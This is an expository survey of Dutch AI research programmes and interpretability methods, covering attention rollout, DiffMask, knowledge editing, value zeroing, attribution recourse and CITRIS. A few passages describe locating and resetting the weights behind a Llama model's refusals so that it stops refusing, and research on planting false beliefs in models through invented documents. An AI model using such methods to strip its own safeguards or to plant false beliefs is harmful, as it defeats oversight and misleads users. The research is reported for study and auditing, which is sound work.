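InDeep is the smallest of the five programmes and the closest to the research on hidden states. Willem Zuidema leads it, with colleagues at the ILLC, the VU, Tilburg, Groningen and Radboud University in Nijmegen. InterpretingDL's *InDeep* lists €2 million from the National Research Agenda, an NWO funding programme, for mid-2021 to mid-2026. The University of Groningen's *NWA-ORC awarded 1.9 million euros to dr. Arianna Bisazza and consortium* gives €1.9 million. Partners such as the telecoms company KPN, the recruitment software firm Textkernel, the consultancy Deloitte and the music service Chordify also contributed in kind.

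The partners helped shape the plan, which was to find out which interpretability methods are useful for which applications. In "justification" tasks, such as searching legal and medical documents, researchers would give users meaningful feedback about a model's output. In "augmentation" tasks, such as machine translation, they would use expert knowledge to improve a model. In "interaction" tasks, a user's corrections would change the system's internal states, perhaps to adapt a speech recogniser to an unfamiliar accent. The Amsterdam group had done something similar in 2018, when it used the correct grammatical number to change a language model's hidden states.

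The public case for the grant is based on reliability, bias and the need to know how a system reached its result. Neither InterpretingDL nor Radboud University's *InDeep* lists alignment or the control of advanced AI as an aim. Even so, safety researchers may find the grant's €2 million more useful than a larger sum spent on applications.

InDeep has also worked to spread those methods. Gabriele Sarti, then a doctoral student, led the development of Inseq, a software library for interpreting models that generate text. InDeep's *Tools and Tutorials* reports that Inseq has been downloaded more than 25,000 times and used in papers at leading venues. The downloads are evidence of interest, but they don't show what people learned with the library. The project's tutorials cover speech models and transformers, and its video series includes two episodes on circuits.

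On 9 October 2026, the InDeep project invited the public to an evening at the university library titled *What if… we want to maintain control over AI?* According to the invitation, the topic is how citizens can "regain a sense of control" over technological developments, which is closer to AlgoSoc's concern than to the safety question the title suggests.

### Learning fairness by repeating other people's experiments

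Fairness also became a compulsory subject in Amsterdam's two-year master's programme in AI. After students asked for a course on responsible AI, the university introduced one in 2019–2020 on fairness, accountability, confidentiality and transparency, known as FACT-AI. Lucic, Bleeker and colleagues (2021) describe the course's first two years in *Reproducibility as a Mechanism for Teaching Fairness, Accountability, Confidentiality, and Transparency*. About 150 students took it in each of those years.

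The course runs for four weeks in January, when first-year students have no other classes. By then they have taken courses in machine learning, deep learning, computer vision and language processing. The course's four topics each get a lecture, as does reproducibility, but students spend most of their time on a group project. Groups of three or four choose a recent paper from a list of 10 to 15, reimplement its method, rerun its experiments and report whether the results support its claims. If the paper's code is already public, they have to extend the method. The teachers pick papers that have at least one public dataset and experiments that can run on a single graphics processor.

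Students also take apart three well-known papers in discussion groups. The one on fairness, by Moritz Hardt and colleagues, proposes a test called equality of opportunity:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 1, *A* = *a*) is the same for every group *a*

Here *Y* = 1 means that a person is qualified, *Ŷ* = 1 means that the system accepts the person, and *A* is the person's group. A job-screening program that rejects qualified women twice as often as qualified men fails this test. The paper on transparency introduces LIME, which explains a single prediction by making small changes to the input and fitting a simple model to how the output changes.

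The confidentiality paper shows how to train a network with differential privacy. A training procedure *M* has this property if, for any two datasets *D* and *D*′ that differ in one record, and any set *S* of possible results,

P(*M*(*D*) ∈ *S*) ≤ *e*^*ε* · P(*M*(*D*′) ∈ *S*) + *δ*

With *ε* = 0.1 and a negligible *δ*, adding or removing one person's record can make any result at most about 10.5% more likely. Someone who sees the trained model can therefore learn very little about whether that person's data were in the training set. The procedure achieves this by limiting how much each record can influence a training step and then adding random noise.

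In the first year, the teaching assistants put the best code in a public repository. In the second, the teachers encouraged groups to enter the international Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge and raised the grades of those that did by 5%. Thirty of the 32 groups entered. The organisers accepted 23 reports for publication, nine of them from Amsterdam. That 39% share must partly reflect how many Amsterdam groups entered, but reviewers were mostly positive, and several reports cast doubt on results in the original papers. Reviewers rejected other reports because they repeated only a fraction of the original work or offered no new insight.

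About two-thirds of the 79 students who filled in the first year's evaluation were satisfied with the course overall, but only 31% were satisfied with the lectures. One student reported becoming more critical "as many papers are not reproducible". Two former students turned their project into a workshop paper on how often explanation methods disagree with one another.

Lucic and colleagues made the course technical partly so that students would not see ethics as a distraction from their real subject, and they later wanted to add perspectives from outside computer science. The course does not cover alignment, but its central skill, checking whether a published method does what its authors claim, is just as useful in alignment research, and some people close to the course went on to do such research. Its helpers included Leon Lang, who later studied learning from human feedback, and Phillip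 Lippe, who worked on recovering causes from images.

### The case for present harms

When the city announced the Civic AI Lab, it pointed to image recognition that works less well on people with darker skin because developers had trained it mostly on pictures of lighter-skinned people. It also cited insurers that use mathematical models to find postcodes with a high risk of burglary and then charge residents more, which increases inequality within the city. Touria Meliani, the deputy mayor for digital affairs, said that AI can put pressure on privacy, free speech and equality before the law, and that the city wanted to protect them.

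Such harms have identifiable victims, and researchers can often measure the harms with existing data. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and used a discriminatory risk-scoring system, which made these harms hard to dismiss as speculation. Akata and colleagues similarly argue that the problem is urgent because organisations already use systems designed without any thought for fairness or accountability.

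The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, adds a practical reason for this research. It treats many systems that affect access to education, jobs or public benefits as high-risk. Their developers will have to examine training data for bias, keep records, make human oversight possible and reach a suitable level of accuracy and robustness. These duties have yet to take effect, but meeting them will require methods and trained people, and ROBUST's list of guarantees overlaps with much of what they cover. AlgoSoc's researchers also study whether the law will work. In October 2025, Helberger, de Vreese and José van Dijck asked in an article for AlgoSoc whether Europe could achieve the aims of its AI rules.

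The Act's preamble lists problems of control and alignment with human intent among the risks of the most capable general-purpose models. The resulting duties fall on the companies that develop these models, which are mostly American and Chinese, so a Dutch hospital or city preparing for the Act has little reason to pay for alignment research.

Two recent ICAI labs focus on public accountability. In May 2025, the University of Amsterdam and the Dutch government opened the OpenGov Lab, which works on finding and interpreting information the government makes public. According to the university's *New AI lab makes open government information easier to find and understand* (2025), the lab began with three doctoral candidates, all employees of the government's organisation for information management, with five expected within a year. The AI Lab for Public Services joined ICAI in February 2026.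 Two Utrecht institutions and the VU run it with partners including the tax authority, the immigration service and the Senate. ICAI says the lab's systems will be "fundamentally aligned with public values such as privacy, transparency, and equal treatment". Here "aligned" refers to the standards a public service should meet, not to the risk of systems escaping their operators' control.

Ghebreab, the Civic AI Lab's director, discussed alignment in an inaugural lecture in December 2023, summarised by openresearch.amsterdam. Ghebreab noted that the world was turning to "AI safety", and that one of its main problems is aligning the values of machines with those of people. Ghebreab argued that people's values conflict and some are bad, and that AI picks up both the conflicts and the faults, so it can do harm despite being aligned, and sometimes because it is. Ghebreab concluded that people should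 first use AI to help them coordinate their values with one another, and then align machines with people.

The argument is strong against the view that alignment alone would make AI good for society, since an insurer's pricing model may do exactly what the insurer wants and still be unjust. The argument is weaker as a reason to put the technical problem second. A society that had settled its disagreements would still need to know whether a powerful system was following its instructions, and people who use AI to reconcile their values need some assurance that it is not steering them towards an outcome of its own.

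## Attribution, masking and editing in transformers, 2020–2023

By 2020, transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most language research. Their attention weights do not reliably explain their outputs, although they can appear to. A head may put 0.8 of its weight on *dogs* just before the model chooses *are*, even if *dogs* did not cause the choice. Saying that *dogs* caused it is an attribution, which assigns each input or component a share of the responsibility for an output. Over the next three years, researchers in Amsterdam and their partners developed three ways of making attributions more reliable, and an early method for editing a fact stored in a language model.

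Researchers already disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, searched for weights that differed as much as possible from a model's own but left its prediction nearly unchanged. They often found such weights, so the model's own were not the only ones that could account for the output. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that this search detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. It could therefore return weights that the trained model would never produce, which are weak evidence about the weights it did produce.

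### Tracing attention back to the words

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, agreed that attention is not an explanation and addressed a narrower problem. Above the first layer, a transformer attends to hidden states, each of which already mixes information from several words. A large weight on the position of *bark* may therefore bring in information from *dogs*.

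Their first method, attention rollout, follows the weights back through the layers. Let *W* be one layer's table of attention weights, averaged over its heads. Each layer also adds a position's old state to whatever attention brings in, through what engineers call a residual connection. To allow for this, Abnar and Zuidema gave half of the weight to the position itself:

*A* = 0.5*W* + 0.5*I*

where *I* is the identity matrix. Rollout then multiplies the adjusted tables, so that for two layers the result is *A*₂*A*₁. Here is an invented example with two tokens. In each pair, the first number is the weight on *dogs* and the second is the weight on *bark*.

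| Position | *W*₁ | *A*₁ | *W*₂ | *A*₂ | Rollout *A*₂*A*₁ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *dogs* | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.80, 0.20 |
| *bark* | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.1, 0.9 | 0.45, 0.55 |

In the second layer, *bark* puts only 0.2 of its attention on *dogs*, but information from the word *dogs* can reach it by two routes. The route through the first-layer state at *dogs* contributes 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the route through the first-layer state at *bark* contributes 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36. The total is 0.45, more than twice the raw attention weight of 0.2.

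The second method, attention flow, treats the same numbers as the capacities of pipes. A route can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so 0.1 can flow from *dogs* by the first route and 0.4 by the second, for a total of 0.5. The total from *bark* is 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7. These totals need not sum to one because the method computes each separately. Flow is also much slower than rollout. Abnar and Zuidema estimate that doubling the length of a text multiplies the computation by four for rollout and by sixteen for flow.

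They tested both methods on a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a verb should be singular or plural. To measure how much each word mattered, they blanked it out and recorded the drop in the probability of the correct answer. They then checked whether attention ranked the words in the same order. In the top layer, the average rank correlation over 2,000 sentences was 0.29 for raw attention, 0.71 for rollout and 0.70 for flow. Both methods clearly improved on raw attention in that layer, but raw attention in the first layer, before much mixing has happened, already reached 0.69. On a larger model that classified film reviews, they compared the rankings with the output's sensitivity to each word, and all three methods did badly, at 0.09, 0.13 and 0.14.

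*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020) objected that these tests compared attention only with other scores from the same network, not with an independent standard of relevance. The equal split in the formula also assumes that attention and the residual connection contribute equally, which may not be true. Rollout ignores the feed-forward blocks and the content of the value vectors.

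Researchers still use rollout, but they are more careful about what it measures. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) treats it as an approximation of how attention spreads information, not an exact account of how hidden states change. According to ILLC, many follow-ups have kept the multiplication but replaced the simple weights with more sophisticated ones.

A different repair is to learn which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, found that averaging attention over heads can be quite inaccurate, so they gave each head *h* in layer *l* its own coefficient *θ*. The score of a passage *s* is then

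score(*s*) = Σ *θ_lh* · attention_*lh*(*s*)

The researchers fitted the coefficients by deleting random parts of many texts and measuring the effect on the model's output. After that, scoring a new text requires no deletions. The scores were about as accurate as those from methods that repeat the deletions for every text, and took much less computation. One use is tracing a model's final answer to particular steps in its written reasoning, which could help someone check that reasoning. The result also settles part of the 2019 dispute by showing that attention weights contain usable evidence about influence, but that researchers need interventions to find out which weights to use.

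### Learning what a model can do without

De Cao, Schlichtkrull and colleagues (2020), in *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?*, explained why deleting words until the output changes can give a misleading picture of which words matter. Suppose a model has to decide whether a list of digits contains more 8s than 1s. A single 8 is enough to get the answer "yes", so a search for the smallest sufficient input will delete everything else. But the model must have counted all the 8s and 1s in the original list, or it would not be right nearly every time. De Cao and colleagues, who worked in Amsterdam and Edinburgh, called this problem hindsight bias, because an input can turn out to be unnecessary even though the model had no basis for ignoring it when processing it.

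Their method, DiffMask, asks what could be discarded given only the information available at a certain layer. A small network reads the hidden states up to that layer and produces a mask value *z_i* for each token. Where *z_i* is 0, a learned vector *b* replaces the token's vector *x_i*:

*x̂_i* = *z_i x_i* + (1 − *z_i*) *b*

The original model then runs again on the masked input. Training looks for the mask with the fewest non-zero values, subject to

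*D*(*y* ‖ *ŷ*) ≤ *m*

where *y* is the original output, *ŷ* is the output after masking, *D* measures the difference between them and *m* is a small tolerance. A choice between 0 and 1 has no gradient to learn from, so De Cao and colleagues drew the mask values from a distribution that often gives exactly 0 but also allows values in between. The final score of a token is the probability that the mask keeps it.

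The researchers designed the model for the digit problem so that they would know how it worked. Its first layer separated the two digits to be counted from the rest, and a recurrent layer then counted them. DiffMask kept every digit when given only the input vectors, but kept only the 8s and 1s, the digits being counted, when given access to the next layer. Its scores for the hidden states matched the known answer almost exactly, with a divergence of 0.00, compared with 0.18 to 0.27 for four other methods.

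They then applied DiffMask to a version of BERT, Google's 2018 language model, that had been trained to answer questions about a passage. One question was where the Broncos, an American football team, had practised for the Super Bowl. The passage gave the answer, Stanford University, and named the team's hotel, the Santa Clara Marriott. An exact search for the smallest sufficient input kept the answer but deleted the question. DiffMask kept the question and all the plausible places at first, and dropped the hotel only after 13 to 16 of the 24 layers. When BERT got a question wrong, the mask still kept the correct answer about 60% of the time, which suggests that the model had not ruled it out.

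De Cao and colleagues rejected human judgements of importance as a standard. People can judge whether an explanation is plausible, but a faulty model may rely on words that no person would choose. This argument is a good answer to the demand for an independent standard that arose with rollout, and it is especially relevant to safety, where the aim is often to find models that do not reason as people expect. But without human judgements, the only cases with a known answer are small artificial models, and success on those may not carry over to BERT.

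Masking also creates inputs unlike any the model encountered in training. *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) measured this problem by how much accuracy models lose on masked text, and found the loss much smaller in models that had been trained on such text. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) also recommends training the model on masked inputs, and warns that unnatural inputs can make an otherwise sound method unfaithful. DiffMask's learned vector *b* is less disruptive than a vector of zeros, but it too was absent from the model's training. Training a model to accept masks changes the model, so this remedy is of little use for explaining a system already in service.

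Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, kept the idea of a learned mask and dealt with several of its weaknesses. Earlier methods of this kind, they note, need careful tuning, train unstably and require a new mask for every level of sparsity. Theirs learns one score *s_i* for each component of the model. At each training step it draws a random budget *k* and sets

*z_i* = *σ*(*s_i* + *c_k*)

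where *σ* squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and *c_k* is whatever constant makes the mask values add up to *k*. Components with low scores get part of their value from a run on a different, natural input, instead of an artificial vector. Because the budget keeps changing, training produces a complete ranking of components, from which researchers can take as many as they need.

The method leads a public benchmark for locating the components behind a behaviour, with an average score of 5.6 against 1.95 for the second-best method. Arora and colleagues point out that the score has no upper limit and mostly rewards large sets of components, so the ratio exaggerates the gap. In a second experiment, more directly relevant to safety, they used the method to find which weights had changed a Llama model's behaviour during its training as an assistant, and reset 1% of the model's weights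 to their earlier values. The model stopped refusing requests but kept its abilities. Such a map could help attackers remove refusal as well as help auditors study how it works.

### Changing one stored fact

Masking a fact's source in a text does not change the facts stored in a model's weights. In *Editing Factual Knowledge in Language Models*, De Cao, Aziz and Titov (2021) wanted to correct errors in these stored facts without retraining the model. For example, one of their models gave "Namibia" as the capital of Namibia. A good edit would change the answer to "Windhoek", even when the question is rephrased, and leave all other answers unchanged.

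Their KnowledgeEditor is a second network that takes in the question, the old answer and the new one, and predicts a change to the first network's weights. For a weight matrix *W*, the change is

Δ*W* = *σ*(*η*) · (*α̂* ⊙ ∇*L* + *β̂*)

Here ∇*L* is the gradient that ordinary training would use to teach the new answer. The matrix *α̂* rescales each of its entries, *β̂* adds a shift, and *σ*(*η*), which lies between 0 and 1, can shrink the whole change. The editor learns to make the new answer likely while keeping the model's other outputs close to what they were, as measured by

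Σ *p*(*c* | *x*′, *θ*) log [ *p*(*c* | *x*′, *θ*) / *p*(*c* | *x*′, *θ*′) ] ≤ *m*

The sum runs over other questions *x*′ and possible answers *c*, and *θ* and *θ*′ are the weights before and after the edit. When the researchers limited the size of the weight change instead, the edited models kept fewer than half of their other answers, because a small change in weights can greatly change what a model does.

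The table compares KnowledgeEditor with ordinary fine-tuning of all layers, on a fact-checking model and a question-answering model. All figures are percentages. The last column is the relative loss of accuracy on the whole task. The paraphrases are machine-generated.

| Method and task | Edit succeeded | Other answers kept | Paraphrases followed | Accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowledgeEditor, facts | 98.80 | 98.14 | 82.69 | 0.10 |
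| KnowledgeEditor, questions | 94.65 | 98.73 | 86.50 | 0.11 |
| Same, trained with paraphrases, facts | 98.50 | 98.55 | 95.25 | 0.24 |
| Same, trained with paraphrases, questions | 94.12 | 98.56 | 91.20 | 0.17 |
| Fine-tuning, facts | 100.0 | 86.95 | 95.58 | 2.25 |
| Fine-tuning, questions | 100.0 | 67.55 | 97.77 | 4.50 |

KnowledgeEditor was the best compromise, but it kept only 98.73% of other answers, so one edit would alter about 127 answers out of 10,000. On the fact-checking task, most of the accidental changes occurred where the model's confidence had already been low. The test was also fairly easy, because the new answers for the question-answering model came from that model's own list of likely alternatives.

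Mitchell and colleagues (2021) criticised the design in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*. KnowledgeEditor is kept small by building *α̂* and *β̂* from pairs of vectors, but this greatly limits the patterns they can form. They suspected that this limit explained its poor results when they tried to edit longer stretches of Wikipedia text, and proposed their own editor, MEND.

Other critics asked whether edits also update related facts. If a model learns that a country has a new president, its answer about the president's spouse should change as well. *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that weight-editing methods updated fewer than half of such related facts on a benchmark of 5,000 edits, and that stating the new fact in the prompt worked better. Edits can also change facts they shouldn't. *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating* (2026) points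 out that most tests check only a list of related facts chosen in advance, so they can miss damage to other facts. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) used ROME, a later editing method, to make a model place China in Antarctica, and this single edit made the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, 50 times higher.

Editing also works less well in practice than its early scores suggested. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) used six later methods to correct a Llama model's wrong answers, then asked it the same questions in the normal way. The average success rate was 38.5%, against about 96% in earlier studies. Those studies had often fed the model the correct earlier words of the answer as it generated the rest, and cut off its output at the length of the correct answer. After 1,000 edits in a row, success fell to about 10%. Yang and colleagues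 did not test KnowledgeEditor, but MEND, a similar method, had a success rate of 33.3%. *CRANE* (2026) reports that in models that write out their reasoning about images and text, edits deep enough to generalise can destroy the format of that reasoning.

By 2025, some safety researchers wanted to plant false beliefs in models, since controlling what a model treats as true could be a useful safeguard. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested whether a planted fact behaves like real knowledge. For example, after planting the claim that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven. They also challenged it to defend the claim, and used probes to compare the claim's hidden states with those of true statements. Precise edits to the weights did badly on all these tests. Fine-tuning on 40,000 invented documents that presupposed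 the claim often worked, except for claims that contradict basic knowledge, such as a false law of gravity.

KnowledgeEditor's technique has not lasted as a practical tool, but editing studies still report versions of the three measures that De Cao, Aziz and Titov used to define the task. These are whether the edit succeeds, whether it carries over to paraphrases and whether it leaves everything else unchanged. Work since 2025 has mainly found that a method can do well on all three without changing what the model does when the fact matters.

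### Silencing one token at a time

Value zeroing came from the InDeep project and returned to the problem that rollout had left open. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers*, wanted to measure how much each token draws on the others at a given layer, taking the whole layer into account. They set the value vector of token *j* to zero, leave the queries and keys alone so that the attention weights stay the same, and recompute the state of token *i*. The score is

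*C_ij* = 1 − cos(*x̃_i*, *x̃_i*^¬*j*)

where *x̃_i* is the layer's normal output at *i* and *x̃_i*^¬*j* is its output without the content of *j*. A score of 0 means that silencing *j* did not change the direction of the vector at all. Deleting *j* from the input would have been simpler, but it would also have changed how the remaining tokens attend to one another.

The main experiment used sentences in which a single word determines the right answer. In *The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne*, only *pictures* determines that the verb is *do* rather than *does*. Mohebbi and colleagues hid the verb, had BERT fill it in, and checked which words BERT drew on at the hidden verb's position. BERT was right 96% of the time, so it must have used the deciding word somewhere. Raw attention identified that word less often than random scores did, while value zeroing identified it better than the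 other attention-based measures across the layers. A probe also tended to read singular or plural from the hidden state more accurately in layers where value zeroing gave the word more weight, with a correlation of 0.65.

The evidence that the scores reflect BERT's decisions is weaker. Their correlation with the effect of blanking out each word was 0.26, or 0.31 after BERT was fine-tuned on the task. These correlations were low, though higher than those of any other method in the comparison. The test also relied on two methods the researchers had themselves criticised. It combined the layers with rollout, whose equal split they had called unjustified, and it judged the scores by deleting input words, which they had called unreliable. Zero is also not necessarily a neutral replacement for a word. De Cao and colleagues had stopped using zero vectors in DiffMask because a model may treat them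 as information.

Researchers have used value zeroing mainly to study language and speech. *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?* (2024) applied it to BERT and GPT-2, and Zuidema's lab has adapted it to speech recognisers. InDeep members taught it alongside circuit discovery in a tutorial on methods made for transformers.

### Advice that people can act on

All these attribution methods are meant to describe a model to researchers, but a person whom a system has turned down usually wants to know what to change. In *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022) proved that providing such advice conflicts with robustness, another common requirement for explanations. Fokkema and van Erven are mathematicians at the University of Amsterdam, and de Heide was then at the Vrije Universiteit.

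Suppose a person has features *x* and can change them by a distance of at most *δ*. An attribution *φ*(*x*) gives every feature a weight, and together the weights form an arrow. The attribution provides recourse if, whenever some reachable point *y* would satisfy the person, the arrow points towards such a point:

*φ*(*x*) = *α*(*y* − *x*), for some *α* > 0

An attribution method is robust if it is continuous, so that a tiny change in the input *x* never makes the attribution jump. People with nearly identical cases then get nearly identical advice. By the theorem, under mild conditions, there is a continuous model for which no attribution method can both provide recourse and be robust.

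Van Erven's struggle to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card inspired the paper's main example. A simplified version is enough to explain the proof. A website accepts a photo only if the background is much lighter or much darker than the person. Let *x* be the background's brightness minus the person's. The website computes *f*(*x*) = *x*² and accepts the photo if the result is at least 1. The applicant can change *x* by up to 1.2.

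If *x* is between −1 and −0.2, only darkening the background can work, so *φ* must be negative. If *x* is between 0.2 and 1, only lightening it can work, so *φ* must be positive. In between, either change would work, so *φ* may have either sign, but it cannot be zero because zero does not indicate which change to make. A continuous function cannot pass from negative to positive without being zero somewhere, so the attribution must either be discontinuous or fail to help someone. The full proof places a similar function along a line in a space with any number of features.

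The conflict between recourse and robustness arises even with a simple quadratic function, so it probably affects most models in use. Fokkema and colleagues found failures in four popular methods, including LIME. On a photo whose subject and background were equally bright, none of the four gave usable advice. Methods that look for the nearest acceptable case always provide recourse, but their advice can change abruptly after a small change in the input. Fokkema and colleagues would give up robustness first, since an applicant needs advice that works. The theorem does not apply to an auditor who only wants to know what a model computed, because the auditor has no decision to reverse.

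One exception is when the acceptable cases form a convex region, with no gaps or dents. Each person then has a single nearest acceptable case, and the advice can change smoothly. Few realistic models are that simple. A more promising option is to list every change that would work instead of just one, so the website would tell the applicant that either a lighter or a darker background will do.

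## Recovering causal variables from images, 2022–2026

The advice about the rejected photo concerned background brightness, a variable that someone had already identified and named. Raw images don't come with such variables. Even a colour image of 64 by 64 pixels consists of 12,288 numbers, and no single one represents the lamp, the switch or the door. Causal representation learning has to recover these variables and a graph of how they affect one another.

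A network that represented a scene in this way should cope better when conditions change. Suppose a robot was trained in a building where the lamp is on whenever the door is open. If its network merged the two into one feature, the robot may make mistakes in a building where they vary separately. With a separate variable for each, only the learned link between them would be wrong. The network should also be easier to inspect, since an overseer could read off the door's state without training a probe.

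In their slides on CITRIS, the first of three related methods, Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues call finding the true causal factors crucial for reasoning, planning and generalisation. In their papers, they also cite robotics and the hope of transferring what a system learns in simulation to the real world. They don't present the methods as work on AI safety, although Magliacane names safety as a goal of her broader research on causality.

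Qualcomm, the university and a Ministry of Economic Affairs scheme funded the research. Lippe, Gavves and Yuki Asano were at QUVA, Sindy Löwe was at the Delta Lab, and Taco Cohen worked for Qualcomm.

### Why video alone is not enough

Consider a ball whose horizontal position *x* and vertical position *y* vary independently, each following a bell curve of the same width. Now tilt the axes by 45 degrees:

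*u* = (*x* + *y*)/√2 and *v* = (*y* − *x*)/√2

The new coordinates also vary independently and follow the same bell curve, so a network that records the ball's position as *u* and *v* accounts for the video exactly as well as one that uses *x* and *y*. More footage of the same kind will never distinguish between them. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed in 1999 that this is a general problem when the images depend non-linearly on the variables.

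CITRIS uses interventions on the filmed scene to distinguish the true axes, *x* and *y*, from the alternatives, *u* and *v*. If someone pushes the ball sideways, *x* jumps and *y* does not, whereas *u* and *v* both jump. Only the true axes match a record of which variable each push was meant to change.

### How CITRIS works

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022), in *CITRIS*, describe a scene by *K* causal variables, *C*₁ to *C_K*. A variable may consist of several numbers, such as the three coordinates of an object's position. Each variable depends on some of the variables one time step earlier, its parents, and on random noise *ε_i*:

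*C_i*(*t*) = *f_i*(parents of *C_i* at *t* − 1, *ε_i*)

The program gets pairs of consecutive images, not the values of these variables. It also gets a label *I_i* for each variable, which is 1 if someone intervened on that variable and 0 otherwise. The label doesn't include the new value, so it might show that someone touched the switch, but not whether the switch is now on.

CITRIS is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder turns an image into a short vector *z*, and its decoder turns *z* back into an image. The method sorts the entries of *z* into groups, one for each causal variable and a group 0 for everything else, and it learns during training which entry belongs in which group. The crucial part is the prior, which predicts the next vector from the current one:

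*p*(*z*(*t*+1) | *z*(*t*), *I*(*t*+1)) = ∏ *p*(*z_i*(*t*+1) | *z*(*t*), *I_i*(*t*+1))

Here *z_i* is the part of the vector in group *i*, the product runs over groups 0 to *K*, and *I*₀ is always 0. Each group's prediction can use the whole previous state, but only that group's own label.

Suppose the encoder has put a mixture of lamp and door into the lamp's group. Whenever someone moves the door, the mixture jumps. The prediction for the lamp's group uses only the lamp's label, so it gives that jump a low probability. Training favours encodings that make the observed changes probable, so it removes the door from the lamp's group.

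The quantity that training minimises has a part for the images and a part for the predictions:

−log *p*(*x* | *z*) + Σ *D*(*q*(*z_i* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z_i* | *z*(*t*), *I_i*))

The first term is large when the decoder reconstructs the image *x* badly. The second measures the difference *D* between the encoder *q*'s output for the image and the prior's prediction. Lippe and colleagues also added a small network, the target classifier, that is trained to predict the labels from each group. It encourages information about a variable to collect in the group that has its label.

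### The ball in two boxes

An intervention may change only part of a variable. Suppose a ball moves along a line divided into two boxes, one covering positions 0 to 1 and the other 1 to 2. The ball moves freely within its box and changes boxes only when someone intervenes. It then keeps its relative position, so a ball at 0.3 lands at 1.3. The ball's position *x* can be treated as one variable or split equally well into two, the box *b* and the position *x*′ within the box. Since the intervention affects only *b*, the data can't show whether *x*′ belongs with *b* or with some other variable in the scene.

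CITRIS therefore aims only for the part that an intervention can change. It considers all the ways of splitting a variable *C_i*, without losing information, into a part *s*_var that may respond to the intervention and a part *s*_inv that doesn't. Given the parents and the label, the two parts must also be independent of each other. Among these splits, the definition picks the one that maximises

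*H*(*s*_inv(*C_i*) | parents of *C_i*)

where *H* measures information content. What remains in *s*_var is the minimal causal variable. For the ball, this is the box, and the position within the box goes into group 0. If the intervention also threw the ball to a random spot inside the new box, the minimal causal variable would be the whole of *x*.

The variables CITRIS identifies therefore depend on what someone can do to the scene. This is useful for a robot, which needs to know what it can control, but less useful for an inspector, because CITRIS puts everything that nobody has intervened on into group 0.

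### The guarantee and its conditions

CITRIS comes with an identifiability theorem. Identifiability is a guarantee that, under stated assumptions and with unlimited data, a method recovers the true variables up to harmless differences, such as measuring an angle in radians instead of degrees. (Leon Lang's later work asks a similar question about human values.) By the theorem, consider the models that give the observed images the highest possible probability, and take one that also puts as much information as possible into group 0. In this model, each of the other groups contains exactly one minimal causal variable and nothing else. The main assumptions are:

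- Every image corresponds to exactly one state of the scene.
- The variables affect one another only from one time step to the next, under rules that stay the same, and have no hidden common causes.
- The program knows which variables each intervention targeted.
- No label is determined by another. If someone always moves the lamp and the door together, for example, the method may be unable to separate them.
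- The vector *z* has enough entries.

These conditions are hard to meet with a real camera. The first fails when one object hides another, or when a still image of a moving ball doesn't show where the ball is heading. When the researchers tested CITRIS on the video game Pong, they added a channel to each image that encoded the ball's velocity.

### Results on rendered scenes

The main test used computer-generated images of an object under a coloured spotlight. The seven variables were the object's position, rotation, colour and shape, the background's colour, and the spotlight's colour and rotation. At each step, each variable had a 10% chance of an intervention.

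The researchers tried two versions. CITRIS-VAE learns everything at once, as described above. CITRIS-NF starts from an ordinary autoencoder already trained to compress the images. It leaves this autoencoder unchanged and trains a normalising flow, an invertible network, to rearrange the compressed vector into the groups.

In the table, "Own" is the average R² with which each group predicts its own variable, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. "Leak" measures how well groups predict variables they should contain no information about, so it should be 0.

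| Method | Teapot, own | Teapot, leak | Seven shapes, own | Seven shapes, leak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CITRIS-NF | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| CITRIS-VAE | 0.96 | 0.02 | 0.89 | 0.10 |
| iVAE, adapted | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.80 | 0.29 |
| SlowVAE | 0.65 | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.23 |

SlowVAE's low scores are unsurprising, because it assumes that the variables are independent and they were not. The adapted iVAE is a better comparison, because it received the same labels as CITRIS but did not tie each group of latent dimensions to one label. However, without its target classifier, CITRIS-VAE's score on the teapot fell from 0.96 to 0.79, almost level with iVAE. Much of its advantage in practice therefore came from the classifier, a training aid that the theorem does not require.

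Another experiment tested more directly the hope that causal variables will hold up under new conditions. The researchers trained the normalising flow on five shapes and tested it on two others, a head and a cow. The R² was 0.94, compared with 0.98 on the familiar shapes, and leakage rose from 0.05 to 0.15. Some loss was unavoidable, since no program can determine which way an unfamiliar object faces by default. But the autoencoder had already been trained on all seven shapes, so only the flow had to generalise.

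On Pong, both versions scored 0.99 or higher. Nobody intervened on the game's score, and CITRIS correctly put it in group 0.

### Effects within a single frame

CITRIS assumes that effects take at least one time step. But when someone flips a light switch, the bulb is already lit by the next frame. An intervention on the switch therefore changes both variables at once, and CITRIS may mix them up. Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2022) extended the method to such cases with iCITRIS, in *Causal Representation Learning for Instantaneous and Temporal Effects in Interactive Systems*.

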